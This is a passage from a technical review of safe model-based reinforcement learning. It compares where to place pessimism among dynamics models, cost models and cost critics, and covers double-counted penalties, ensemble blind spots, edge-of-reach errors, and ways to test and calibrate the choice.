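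LAMBDA's results suggest that the net effect was limited on at least one task, where its final policies came close to the budget. An agent that greatly overestimated its costs would have stayed further below the budget. Underestimates elsewhere in the critic may have offset some of the increase.

The shield by Kwon and colleagues deliberately trains its cost critics on targets that use the higher estimate from two randomly drawn critics, and it takes a maximum again when it chooses actions. If the two critics' errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the higher estimate is too high by 0.028 on average. With one-step targets and a discount of 0.99, this error builds up to 2.8. However, a policy that favours actions whose cost is underestimated pushes the targets down, so some of this increase may only correct that bias.

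### When a Lagrange multiplier compounds a penalty

Many of these agents enforce the budget with a Lagrange multiplier $\nu$, the weight that primal-dual algorithms put on cost and raise while the estimated cost is over budget. With $\nu=20$, adding a penalty of 0.5 to the cost lowers the agent's objective by 10. Real cost is multiplied by the same $\nu$, so this is not double counting. If training settles on a policy whose penalized cost equals the budget, the penalty has tightened the constraint only by its own size.

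The two penalties compound when training cannot converge. For example, if the lowest achievable penalized cost is 6 and the budget is 5, $\nu$ keeps rising, and the agent eventually ignores reward and only avoids uncertainty.

A temporary excess can also have lasting effects. Suppose the multiplier $\nu$ changes at each update by 0.01 times the gap between penalized cost and budget. Early in training, uncertainty is high, and the penalized cost is 10 over budget for 500 updates, which raises $\nu$ to 50. When the models improve, the penalized cost drops to 1 below budget. It then takes another 5,000 updates for $\nu$ to return to zero, and during that time the agent's objective still weights cost according to the earlier uncertainty.

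LAMBDA's objective also penalizes the square of the excess. For a cost that is $x$ over budget, the penalty is $\nu x+\tfrac12\mu x^2$, where $\mu$ is a weight that does not decrease during training. With $\nu=2$ and $\mu=1$, an excess of 2 gives a penalty of 6. If repeated maxima double the estimated excess to 4, the penalty rises to 16.

A method can also penalize the same uncertainty through both reward and cost. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) learns from a fixed dataset and enforces the budget with a multiplier $\nu$. For actions that are unsafe or missing from the data, it raises the estimated cost and lowers the estimated reward. If an unfamiliar action loses 1 unit of estimated reward and gains 1 unit of estimated cost, the total penalty at $\nu=20$ is 21. Both corrections can be legitimate, since the agent may be wrong about the reward as well as the cost. But the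 cost correction alone strongly discourages the action, so the reward correction adds little protection.

DOPE does the opposite and raises the estimated reward of unfamiliar actions. The increase includes the dynamics bonus multiplied by $H/(d-d_b)$, which is 3 for 30-step episodes and a baseline policy 10 below the budget. In the problem without penalties, and with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the optimal multiplier can be at most $H/(d-d_b)$. If the multiplier were any larger, the baseline policy would beat every policy that uses the whole budget. The reward bonus is therefore large enough to offset the dynamics bonus in the constraint, even when the multiplier is at its maximum. The agent keeps its incentive to explore, while the constraint still contains the full penalty.

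## When no penalty registers the error

Double counting makes an agent too cautious, but missed uncertainty, an error that no penalty registers, makes a policy look safer than it is. Raising the weight on a penalty does not help, because any weight multiplied by an estimated uncertainty of zero is still zero. Upper bounds from several cost models or critics have the same weakness, because when all the estimates agree, the bound is no higher than any one of them.

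### Dynamics models that agree on a wrong prediction

Disagreement within a dynamics ensemble measures how differently the networks fill gaps in their data, not how far their predictions are from the truth. Suppose the robot has a 0.001 chance of tipping over on each step and has fallen once in 1,000 steps. Each network's resampled copy of the data has a 37 percent chance of leaving out the fall, but the chance that all five copies leave it out is only 0.7 percent, so the fall can still show up as disagreement. If the robot has never fallen in those 1,000 steps, which is about as likely, no resampling can produce a fall. All five networks then predict that the robot stays upright, the penalty for tipping is zero, and the policy's predicted cost is zero although its true cost is 9.0.

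More data does not help if the networks cannot represent the dynamics. Frauenknecht and colleagues treat disagreement between the networks as a good proxy for dynamics error only when the model has enough capacity. If five networks are too small to represent a wet patch 20 centimetres wide, they all smooth over it, and extra data makes them agree more closely on the same wrong prediction.

The same pattern appears outside reinforcement learning. In a synthetic example in *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of epistemic uncertainty estimates, regularization kept an ensemble from fitting the true function in one region. The networks agreed there, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty was low, and the error appeared as aleatoric uncertainty even though the data had almost no noise. A penalty on disagreement would miss such an error. A penalty on the predicted width, like the one CAP used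 on HalfCheetah, might catch it but would also penalize real randomness.

*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that separately trained networks had different weights but computed nearly the same function. Their predictions still agreed on shifted inputs, where their errors grew. The ensemble improved the likelihood score by less than 3 percent. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on learned engineering simulations, likewise warns that highly correlated networks give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate.

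Agreement within an ensemble often does indicate low error, though. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) tested an ensemble on a pendulum whose exact dynamics were known, so the true error could be computed everywhere. The regions of low disagreement coincided with those of low error. This is a favourable case, because a pendulum has only two state variables and no hidden hazards.

Frauenknecht and colleagues recommend ending a rollout when it leaves the region of low disagreement, as Dyna-SAuR does, and also when its accumulated uncertainty exceeds a limit. These rules keep the agent close to its data, where shared errors are less likely, but they rely on the same ensemble disagreement and so cannot detect an error that the members share. Detecting one requires comparing predictions with new real transitions, or using an ensemble whose members differ in architecture as well as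 in starting weights.

### Simulated states that drift back to familiar ones

Agents that learn from camera images usually simulate in a latent space, a compact internal code for what the camera shows. LAMBDA and SafeDreamer both do this. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested whether disagreement still tracks error in the kind of latent model used by Dreamer, a popular family of agents.

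They trained agents on four simulated control tasks, with five runs of a million steps each, and added an ensemble of five networks that predict the next latent state. For each run, they picked the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest, and simulated 50 steps from each state ten times. They then executed the same actions in the real environment and compared the body positions.

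The position error grew along rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states. Disagreement stayed low for the familiar ones. For the unfamiliar ones, it began high but soon fell to the same low level, while the predictions remained wrong. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which the latent model pulls a rollout back towards situations that are common in the training data. When an ensemble that predicted physical states directly was tested on HalfCheetah, its unfamiliar rollout became unstable and its disagreement stayed high, so a penalty would have registered the error. The evidence for the attractor effect is visual, and Berger and colleagues describe the effect as an observation rather than a definitive finding.

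The simulated rewards were also systematically too high, probably because the trained agent did well in the familiar situations. The experiment did not include costs, but if most of the training data is safe, the same drift would make simulated costs too low. A simulated robot that starts to skid might return to normal driving within a few steps. A penalty of 0.5 on three uncertain steps would then add only 1.5 to the predicted cost, even if the real skid would end in a fall.

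Berger and colleagues doubt that better uncertainty estimates alone can fix this and suggest changing the latent model. In the meantime, restarting rollouts often from real observations should help, since one-step predictions stayed accurate when the latent state was continually updated with new images. Tracking a running total of uncertainty may also help, because the total does not fall when the rollout returns to familiar states. Frauenknecht and colleagues developed this method for physical states and leave its use in latent models to future work.

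### A small error in the variable that decides a collision

Even when the dynamics models disagree, a penalty that weights uncertainty equally everywhere can be far too small near a hazard. Suppose five models predict a robot's next position. On an open floor, their predictions spread over about 10 centimetres, and all are safe. In a doorway, the spread is only 1 centimetre, but one model predicts contact with the frame, which leads to a future cost of 50. A penalty of 10 per metre of spread adds 1.0 on the open floor and only 0.1 in the doorway.

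Kwon and colleagues' diagnostics for their shield show that state error can be a poor guide to cost error. They measured the error of the predicted latent state in five environments, using 50 test tasks in each, and how much this error changed the critics' estimate of later cost. SafeDarkRoom, a grid world with hidden obstacles, had the smallest state error, at 0.0025, and the largest change in estimated cost, at 0.36. HalfCheetah had the largest state error, at 0.046, and the smallest change in estimated cost, at 0.043. The exact ratios mean little because latent spaces and cost scales differ between environments, but ranking the environments by state error would still have put SafeDarkRoom last, despite its having the largest cost error.

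The remedy is to measure the models' disagreement in units of future cost. The agent passes each model's predicted next state through the cost critic and penalizes the spread of the results. On the open floor this spread is zero. In the doorway the five values are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 50, with a standard deviation of 20. The offline method MOBILE penalizes a similar quantity for reward. However, if the critic assigns no cost to touching the frame, the spread is zero in both places.

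### Cost predictors that have never seen a violation

Cost predictors trained without any collisions can all output zero, since that fits their data perfectly. The evidence that this happens in practice is indirect. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that disagreement between ensemble members falls below the true epistemic uncertainty when the training objective determines the predictor uniquely. When it does not, as with an ensemble trained once on a fixed dataset, the disagreement away from the data comes from the random starting weights. In the paper's linear case, the ensemble's variance is $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ times the correct value, where $\alpha$ is the scale of the starting weights and $\tau$ is the scale that would correctly represent prior uncertainty. If $\alpha$ is a tenth of $\tau$, the ensemble's standard deviation is a tenth of what it should be.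 The networks may therefore disagree about unfamiliar places, but by an amount unrelated to the danger there.

Ensembles do not always agree where they lack data. In Ni and colleagues' two-armed slot machine, the reward predictors disagreed strongly about the untried arm. But the rewards from the familiar arm varied between 0 and 1, so no single constant fitted them all. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, found that critic ensembles could need an additional penalty on unfamiliar actions when the data came only from experts. They suggest that an ensemble cannot predict the results of bad actions if the data contain none. A dataset without accidents also lacks examples of those results.

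One remedy is to make the ensemble members predict different things in unfamiliar places. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* describes an ideal ensemble for a region without data, where half of the members predict that an event almost never happens and the other half predict that it almost always does. If the predictions are 0.01 and 0.99, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so the mean plus one standard deviation is 0.99. A designer could approximate this ensemble by training half of the cost predictors with artificial collision labels far from the data.

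A Gaussian process with fixed settings also avoids the collapse, because its standard deviation depends on where the measurements were taken, not on their values. A hundred measurements of zero cost give the same standard deviation at a distant point as a hundred collisions at the same locations would. A third option is to use the conservative cost functions that PROCO builds from a written description of the danger.

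If some collisions have been recorded, a designer can test for confident agreement directly. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines average wrong agreement as the share of all pairwise comparisons in which two models agree and are both wrong. If five cost predictors all miss the same two of ten held-out collisions and get the other eight right, the average wrong agreement is 0.2.

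### The edge-of-reach problem

A critic can be wrong even when the dynamics and cost models are perfect. Suppose an agent learns from a fixed dataset in which a robot stays inside a marked area. The agent simulates rollouts from recorded positions, with 15 steps of at most 10 centimetres each. A rollout can get up to 1.5 metres outside the area, and it can reach the outermost 10 centimetres of that range only on its last step. The agent uses the critic's estimates in this strip as training targets for earlier states, but it never corrects them because no rollout continues from there.

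Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) call such states edge-of-reach in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that an error $\epsilon$ at the last of $k$ simulated steps adds $\gamma^{k-t}\epsilon$ to the error in the estimate at step $t$. If a staircase in the outer strip has a true future cost of 50 but the critic's estimate is 0, the predicted cost 15 steps earlier is about 43 too low at a discount of 0.99.

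The experiments of Sims and colleagues concern reward. They replaced MOBILE's learned dynamics with the exact simulator, keeping the rollouts at one or five steps. With no model error left, its uncertainty penalty was zero. The table gives average scores over three datasets per robot, with six runs each, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. RAVL is their own method, which has no dynamics penalty and is pessimistic about the critic instead:

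| Robot | MOBILE, learned dynamics | MOBILE, exact dynamics | RAVL, learned dynamics | RAVL, exact dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

MOBILE's score fell by more than 80 percent on five of the nine datasets, even though the simulator was now exact. Every penalty on dynamics uncertainty vanishes when the dynamics are exact, so the same result applies to MOPO and similar methods. An engineer with an exact simulator would run longer rollouts, so the experiment helps diagnose the cause but does not represent realistic use.

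Other tests point to the same cause. Without any penalty, the critics' estimates on a learned model grew beyond $10^{10}$. Errors in predicted reward could explain this only if the predicted rewards were about $10^8$ per step, but they averaged between 2 and 5 and were no higher than the true ones. Training also collapsed in a small two-dimensional task with exact dynamics, where the final policy moved toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the reward. Replacing the critic's estimates with correct values only at edge-of-reach states solved the problem completely, although these were just 0.4 percent of the states used in training.

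RAVL trains an ensemble of critics, ten in most tasks, and uses the lowest estimate in the training target. A term in the training loss keeps the critics diverse. In the small task they disagreed much more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere, so taking the minimum lowered the estimates where they were unreliable. Dynamics penalties help partly by accident, because dynamics models also tend to disagree far from the data. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the critics' disagreement was between 0.27 and 0.49 on three datasets. RAVL did better on image-based tasks when it kept a dynamics penalty, so the two kinds of pessimism can also complement each other.

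### What carries over from reward to cost

Reward critics and cost critics have the same gap in training. A cost critic also uses estimates for last-step states that no rollout continues from, and the same formula carries errors in those estimates back to earlier states. Underestimating cost is the dangerous error, so the agent should take the highest of several cost estimates instead of the lowest.

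Costs are never negative, so a designer can clip the cost critic's estimates at zero and rule out the runaway growth seen with reward. However, an estimate of zero is enough to make a staircase look safe, and an untrained network's output is often close to zero. If all the cost critics start near zero and are never corrected at an edge-of-reach state, their maximum there is also close to zero. Diversity between the critics therefore matters more for cost than for reward. A designer could start the cost critics at high values, or train them towards a high cost at the last step of rollouts that end far from the data.

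An agent that keeps learning in the real environment eventually corrects the error, because once it reaches the strip, new rollouts can start there. In a safety problem, though, reaching the strip may already be the accident the agent was supposed to avoid.

Longer rollouts reduce the problem by leaving less of the estimate to the critic. Ni and colleagues ended a rollout only when the ensemble's disagreement exceeded a chosen percentile of the disagreement found in the dataset. With the threshold at the maximum, rollouts often lasted hundreds of steps and the average score on 12 locomotion datasets was 80.1. The score fell to 45.1 with a threshold at the 99th percentile and to 22.5 with one at the 90th, mostly because the critics severely overestimated reward. This complicates the advice to end rollouts at the first sign of uncertainty, because a strict threshold keeps dynamics errors small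 but makes the estimate depend more on the critic. Using five dynamics models instead of 100 also lowered the score, from 80.1 to 65.9.

Removing the critic does not solve the problem, because the agent then scores only the steps within the horizon. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a case in which one action gives an immediate reward but causes a loss of $M$ after the horizon. Such an agent picks this action however large $M$ is. In a cost problem, $M$ could be the cost of an accident one step after the horizon.

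### Critics that share a model or a training target

Critics trained on the same simulator can agree even where it is wrong, as the earlier example of five critics trained without tipping showed. Adding real transitions to their training data can help if the real data include the event. For reward, Ni and colleagues found that the common choice of 5 percent real data often performed poorly, and that a larger share limited the agent's reliance on the model.

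Agreement can also come from the training target. With independent targets, each critic bootstraps from its own estimate. With a shared target, all critics learn from one combined value:

$$y_i=c+\gamma\,\hat Q_c^{\,i}(s',a')\qquad\text{or}\qquad y=c+\gamma\Big(\operatorname{mean}_i\hat Q_c^{\,i}(s',a')+\operatorname{std}_i\hat Q_c^{\,i}(s',a')\Big)$$

Bootstrapping every critic from the plain average is the simplest way to lose a high cost estimate from one of them. Suppose there are five critics, each paired with its own dynamics model, and only one model includes the move that tips the robot over. All five critics correctly assign a future cost of 100 to a tipped robot. With independent targets, their estimates are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 9.0. If they all bootstrap from the average instead, four estimates settle at 1.9 and the fifth at 2.0. The maximum drops from 9.0 to 2.0, which is below the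 budget of 5, so a policy that exceeds the budget is accepted.

A shared target that includes a safety margin seems safer, but Ghasemipour and colleagues showed that it can undo the pessimism. Their analysis is for reward and very wide networks, and for cost the signs reverse. Let $e$ be the part of a critic's prediction that the data leave undetermined, which varies with the starting weights. Let $C$ describe how strongly each recorded target influences the estimates at the next states, and let $M=1+\gamma C+\gamma^2C^2+\dots$ add up this influence over repeated bootstrapping. The margins that the two kinds of target add to the cost are

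$$\text{independent: }\sqrt{\mathbb E\big[(Me)^2\big]}\qquad\qquad\text{shared: }M\sqrt{\mathbb E\big[e^2\big]}$$

The shared margin can be negative because raising a network's prediction in one place can lower it in another, which makes some entries of $C$ negative. Suppose the undetermined parts at two states, A and B, have standard deviations of 1 and 2, and raising the target at B by 1 lowers the estimate at A by 0.9. The shared margin at A is then $1-0.9\times2=-0.8$, so adding this safety margin lowers the estimated cost. With independent targets and uncorrelated errors, the margin is a square root and can't be negative. At A it is $\sqrt{1^2+1.8^2}$, or about 2.1.

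To check that this actually happens, Ghasemipour and colleagues generated 1,000 small random problems with linear critics and discarded those in which training would diverge. In 221 of the problems, the shared target made at least one estimate optimistic. Each problem had 25 recorded steps and 60 input variables, so the critics had to extrapolate a lot.

Benchmark results for reward support the concern. In mazes that a four-legged robot had to cross, both shared targets tested (the mean minus the standard deviation, and the minimum) failed completely. Independent targets scored about 72 out of 100 on each of the two largest mazes with 64 critics, and 47 and 58 with four. The shared and independent versions differed by only two lines of code. On easier locomotion tasks, a shared minimum over four critics did as well as independent targets, but with 64 critics its score dropped sharply on 7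 of 12 datasets.

RAVL's remedy for edge-of-reach states is itself a shared minimum. It worked well with ten to thirty critics and a diversity term, on locomotion tasks where Ghasemipour and colleagues also found small shared ensembles adequate. Both results support giving each critic an independent target and applying pessimism when the agent chooses actions or updates its policy. CAL already does this for cost, but only with real data. Nobody has yet tested in a simulator whether independent cost critics disagree enough at edge-of-reach states.

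The critics should also be separate networks. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried ensembles that need less compute because their members share most of their layers, but on the mazes these failed for most settings. With 64 separate networks, however, training ran at about a ninth of the speed of training with a single critic.

### How often a pessimistic cost critic is pessimistic enough

Kwon and colleagues directly tested cost critics outside their training conditions, which is rare. In three navigation environments, they placed goals and obstacles at the centre of the map in training and at its edges in testing. For HalfCheetah and Ant, they tested new target speeds from the same range as in training.

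At each step they tested whether the critics' estimate was at least as high as the cost of the step plus the discounted estimate for the predicted next state. An estimate that fails this test is too low by the critics' own standard. The table shows how often the mean and the maximum of four critics passed, and the average shortfall in each environment's own cost units:

| Environment | Passed, mean | Passed, maximum | Shortfall, mean | Shortfall, maximum |
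|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 67% | 72% | 169 | 67 |
| Point robot | 93% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Car robot | 79% | 90% | 11.0 | 0.10 |
| HalfCheetah | 73% | 71% | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Ant | 89% | 90% | 1.09 | 0.72 |

Even the maximum failed on 10 to 30 percent of steps, and in two environments it did slightly worse than the mean. It can do worse because it raises the estimate for the next state as well as the current one. For example, suppose two critics estimate 4 and 5 for the current state and 3 and 6 for the next, with no step cost and no discount. The mean passes because it is 4.5 for both states, but the maximum fails because it rises from 5 to 6.

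Critics that all predict zero pass this test until the first accident, a limit it shares with the shield's theorem. Only comparing their predictions with costs measured over whole real episodes can expose them.

### Which placement detects which error

The table below assumes that the uncertainty estimates come from ensembles. "Critic" means an upper bound over several cost critics.

| Error | Dynamics | Cost model | Critic | Remedy |
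|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar transition on which dynamics models disagree | Yes | No | If each critic has its own dynamics model | Uncertainty penalty or worst-case model |
| Wrong transition on which all dynamics models agree | No | No | If critics also learn from real data that contain the event | New real transitions; more varied models |
| Latent rollout that drifts back to familiar states | Only in its first steps | No | No | Restarts from real observations; a running total of uncertainty |
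| Small state error at the edge of a hazard | Too weakly | No | If each critic has its own dynamics model | Penalty on the spread of predicted future cost |
| Unfamiliar step cost on which cost models disagree | No | Yes | If each critic has its own cost model | Upper bound on the step cost |
| No violations in the data, so all cost models predict zero | No | No | No | Cautious assumptions away from the data |
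| Edge-of-reach state | Not if the dynamics model is accurate | No | If the critics disagree there | Diverse critics; longer rollouts |
| Mistake in a target that all critics share | No | No | No | Separate networks with independent targets |
| Cost after the horizon, with no critic | No | No | – | A cost critic |

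## Choosing, tuning and testing a placement

A designer can choose a placement by measuring which learned part makes the predicted cost too low, then checking by experiment that the penalties account for that error only once. The steps below are a synthesis based on the error split and the failures described above, not an established procedure.

### Is the cost function known?

A cost model that is an exact formula over observed quantities needs no pessimism. If the observations are camera images, the agent must first estimate the distances or speeds in the formula. The designer should then apply the formula to those estimates on held-out images and treat any difference from the true cost as cost-model error.

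Ma and colleagues prove CAP's guarantee for a known cost, but in their larger experiments a neural network predicts the cost, and the penalty covers only the dynamics model. Yarden As and colleagues suggest that LAMBDA could improve with prior knowledge of how states map to costs. A known cost formula removes a source of error and a penalty to tune, so finding one is worth some effort.

### Measuring each part on real data

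The measurements need whole real episodes that none of the learned parts trained on. Holding out random steps from training episodes is a poor substitute, because those steps are nearly identical to neighbouring steps in the training data. The episodes should also come from the current policy, because the critic estimates that policy's future cost, and because optimization tends to find policies on which the learned parts make larger errors than they do on older data.

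The designer measures the dynamics model's next-state error in the variables that affect cost, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and reports it separately for steps near a hazard. Replaying recorded actions over the full rollout length also helps, since a rollout can drift even when one-step predictions are accurate.

The main measure of a cost model is the share of unsafe steps it labels unsafe, along with the share of safe steps it flags by mistake. The designer should count incidents rather than steps, because twenty consecutive steps of contact with one wall are closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty. Even if a cost model catches 20 out of 20 independent incidents, its true catch rate could be as low as 86 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

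The designer can test the critic by comparing its estimate at a state with the discounted cost that followed. This takes many episodes when accidents are rare. The earlier robot, with a 0.00025 chance of tipping over on each step, has a cost with a standard deviation of 10.8. Ten test episodes, the number As and colleagues used for LAMBDA, would give a standard error of 3.4. The 128 that Wendl and colleagues used for SOOPER would give 0.95, and reducing the standard error to 0.5 would take about 470. Ten episodes are less of a problem on LAMBDA's own tasks, where costs are small and frequent.

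### Putting the errors in the same unit

These measurements come in metres, percentages and units of cost, so they do not show which part matters most. To compare them, the designer can add up three quantities along each real episode:

$$\sum_t\gamma^t\Big[\underbrace{c_t-\hat c_t}_{\text{cost model}}+\underbrace{\gamma\big(\hat V_c(s_{t+1})-\bar V_t\big)}_{\text{dynamics}}+\underbrace{\hat c_t+\gamma\bar V_t-\hat V_c(s_t)}_{\text{critic}}\Big]$$

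Here $c_t$ is the measured cost, $\hat c_t$ the predicted cost of the same step, and $\bar V_t$ the critic's average estimate over the next states that the dynamics model predicts. Each step adds the critic's estimate for the next state and the following step subtracts it, so most of the terms cancel. The three sums therefore add up to the episode's real discounted cost minus the critic's estimate at the start, apart from a leftover that is negligible in long episodes. The sums are already weighted by the horizon.

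Suppose the critic's estimate is 2 at both the current state and the next state that the dynamics model predicts, but the robot ends up much closer to a shelf, where the estimate is 7. If the real and predicted step costs are both zero, the dynamics sum grows by $0.99\times(7-2)=4.95$ and the critic sum falls by 0.02.

The total is reliable, but an error can be counted in the wrong sum. If the dynamics model lacks tipping and the critic's estimate for a tipped robot is zero, the fall adds nothing to the dynamics sum, and every later step on the ground adds 1 to the critic sum before discounting. The direct measurements are still necessary because the error in predicted tilt angle shows that the problem comes from the dynamics model.

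The calculation works for any estimate of future cost, so an agent that plans with rollouts should replace $\hat V_c$ with its full estimate, rollout plus critic. The rollout length can change which of the two dominates. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) tested the learned dynamics of TD-MPC2, a widely used model-based agent, in a planner with no estimate of reward beyond the rollout. On two swing-up tasks, the planner did little better than chance with rollouts of up to 10 steps and needed 20 to 50 steps to succeed. At those lengths, it earned a return of about 900 with a model that received exact states. With a model that received images, its return levelled off at about 550 on one task and 400 on the other because the model's errors accumulated.

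That test concerned reward, but cost involves the same trade-off. TD-MPC2 itself plans only three steps ahead, so in a cost version with a discount of 0.99, the critic's estimate would have a weight of 97 percent. The designer should repeat the measurement whenever the rollout length changes.

### Choosing the part and the uncertainty estimate

Pessimism belongs on the part with the largest positive sum. A part does not need a penalty if its sum is tiny compared with the budget. If two sums are similar, the designer can avoid adding two margins by training several complete sets of models and using the highest total. Repairing an error with a known cause, for example by collecting data where the model is wrong, is better than penalizing it.

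A penalty also needs an uncertainty estimate that is large where the error is large. To check this, the designer can sort the held-out steps by estimated uncertainty and see whether the most uncertain tenth contains most of the underestimated cost. If it contains only about a tenth of that cost, the penalty mainly adds noise.

The choice of estimate can matter a great deal. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Sten van Wolfswinkel (2024), in *Acting in the Face of Uncertainty*, compared several within a single agent. The agent learned a model of a simplified version of the video game Breakout from 5 million recorded frames, then planned up to 32 steps ahead without a critic. The pessimism concerned reward, not cost:

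| Uncertainty estimate | Average score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 | 0.44 |
| Disagreement among five networks | 10.59 | 1.58 |
| How often the data contain the state and action | 9.89 | 0.57 |
| Variation when parts of one network are switched off at random | 5.61 | 0.34 |

With three runs each, the difference between the two best methods is well within the error. The count-based score comes from forbidding rare combinations of state and action, since subtracting a penalty for them did not help. This score is an upper limit, because the planner used the real game to look up the counts. Forbidding rare combinations worked best on data from a player that always chose the best-rated action, while the ensemble worked best on the other datasets. However, van Wolfswinkel trained only one model per method and dataset.

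The ensemble improved the score only when the penalty was active, so the gain did not come from having more networks alone. The penalty may have worked because each network simulated its own sequence of states, and the penalty was the spread in the rewards they predicted. It therefore measured how much the networks' disagreement mattered for the task, as a penalty on the spread of predicted future cost would.

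In a more recent comparison by Vignola and colleagues, SBSRL earned nearly the same average reward on the cart-pole task, between −274.8 and −275.1, with each of the three ways of sampling dynamics functions described earlier. Neither comparison moves the pessimism from one learned part to another, so both help more with choosing an estimate than with choosing a placement.

### Setting the strength

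If the budget allows some accidents, the designer can adjust the strength of the pessimism using the measured real cost, as CAP does with its adaptive weight. In its larger experiments, CAP estimates that cost from a single episode, so the estimate is very noisy when accidents are rare. With a 0.00025 chance of tipping per step, 78 percent of 1,000-step episodes contain no fall. At a budget of 5 and a learning rate of 0.01, each episode without a fall lowers the weight by 0.05, while an episode with a fall near the start has a cost of almost 100 and raises the weight by about 0.95. Averaging over ten or more episodes makes the weight steadier but slower to respond.

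*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) presents SPOWL, which instead uses the cost critic to adjust the planner's safety threshold during training, so that the agent takes more risk as it learns. If the critic underestimates costs, the threshold could loosen too early, so the critic needs testing before it is used this way.

Where violations are unacceptable, waiting for real costs is not an option, and the strength has to come from calibrated bounds. Conformal prediction, a standard statistical method, derives such bounds from held-out errors. For each of $n$ held-out episodes, the designer finds the largest ratio between the actual prediction error and the estimated uncertainty $\sigma$. The multiplier $\beta$ is then the $k$-th smallest of these ratios, with

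$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

With 199 episodes and $\alpha=0.05$, $\beta$ is the 190th smallest ratio. A new episode under the same conditions then stays within $\beta\sigma$ on every step with at least 95 percent probability. A 99 percent guarantee requires at least 99 episodes, and a 99.9 percent guarantee requires at least 999. Calibrating single steps takes less data but gives a much weaker guarantee. If each step has a 99 percent chance of staying within its bound and the steps are independent, a 100-step episode stays within bounds on every step only 37 percent of the time.

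*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) combines conformal bounds with robust planning for agents that work from images. Such bounds hold only under the conditions in which they were calibrated, so the designer has to recalibrate after each substantial policy change and needs a safe fallback, such as SOOPER's prior policy, while collecting new calibration data.

For methods that sample plausible models, Vignola and colleagues suggest using as many models as the computer can handle and then choosing the margin.

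### Removing one penalty at a time

The quickest test for double counting needs no training. The designer takes a fixed policy whose real cost is known and computes its predicted cost with each penalty on separately, then with all of them on. Each penalty should add about as much as the sum measured for its own part. If the critic sum is 1 but an upper bound over several critics adds 4, the bound is probably also covering another source of error, often the dynamics.

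The second test retrains the agent without one of the penalties. If the real cost stays within budget and reward rises, the penalty was unnecessary or overlapped with another. Two overlapping penalties can each look unnecessary because the remaining one still compensates for the error, so the designer should remove one and retest before considering removing the other. This test should be run in a simulator or with a safe fallback, since removing a penalty that the agent needs will cause accidents.

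It is also worth removing the cost constraint itself, so that the penalty does not get credit for what the constraint achieves alone. Ma and colleagues also tested a planner with neither the constraint nor the penalty, shown here beside two of their earlier results:

| Version | HalfCheetah cost (limit 152) | HalfCheetah reward | Car-Racing cost (limit 0) | Car-Racing reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
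| Constraint and adaptive penalty | 144 | 1,456 | 0.4 | 21.7 |
| Constraint only | 198 | 1,588 | 9.3 | 26.9 |
| Neither | 344 | 2,331 | 202 | 40.3 |

On Car-Racing, the constraint alone removed 95 percent of the cost, and the penalty removed most of the rest. On HalfCheetah, the agent met the limit only with the penalty.

A test that removes the pessimism should change nothing else, and it should be repeated with different starting data as well as different random seeds. Vignola and colleagues trained five initial models on the same recorded data, then continued training each one in five separate online runs. This design can show whether a violation comes from a bad initial model or from chance during later training.

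### Testing in shifted conditions

A removal test cannot reveal an error that no penalty reflects, because every version of the agent has that error. To find such errors, the designer changes the environment and records the real cost, the predicted cost and the average penalty. If all three rise, the penalty has responded to the change. If only the real cost rises, the agent is failing to account for some uncertainty, and the table of errors and placements in the previous section lists possible remedies.

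Wendl and colleagues' experiments suggest changes to try when testing a placement. They varied the length of a pole, the length of a walking robot's torso, ground friction and motor strength, and added random noise to the actions. They also started SOOPER from three prior policies that differed in caution, and it satisfied the constraint with all three. On a camera-based cart-pole task, they trained the image encoder under altered physics and reused it on the true task, where SOOPER also stayed within budget.

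Changing the test conditions gradually is more informative than making a single large change, because it shows how far conditions can move before the real cost exceeds the budget. Tests should also include hazards missing from the training data, such as a wet patch. After 100 episodes without a violation, the chance of a violation per episode could still be about 3 percent.

### What each placement costs to compute

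Suppose one training step simulates 15 steps from each of 1,000 recorded states. The table counts the work for simple versions of each method, using five models or five critics where a method needs several:

| Method | Dynamics-network passes | Critic evaluations | Critics to update | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no pessimism | 15,000 | 15,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest cost over five sampled models | 75,000 | 75,000 | 1 | 1 |
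| Separate constraint for each of five models | 75,000 | 75,000 | 1 | 5 |
| Per-step penalty from an ensemble | 75,000 | 15,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Single-pass uncertainty with its own limit | 15,000 | 15,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Upper bound over five critics | 15,000 | 75,000 | 5 | 1 |

A per-step penalty from an ensemble needs as many dynamics passes as a sampled worst case, because all five networks must predict every step. It requires less critic computation, because there is only one set of rollouts. *Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* uses a single-pass method instead and describes its overhead as modest.

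Critic ensembles can take less compute to run than one would expect from the number of critics. According to *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026), TD-MPC2 has five reward critics and computes each training target from only two of them, chosen at random, though it still has to update all five.

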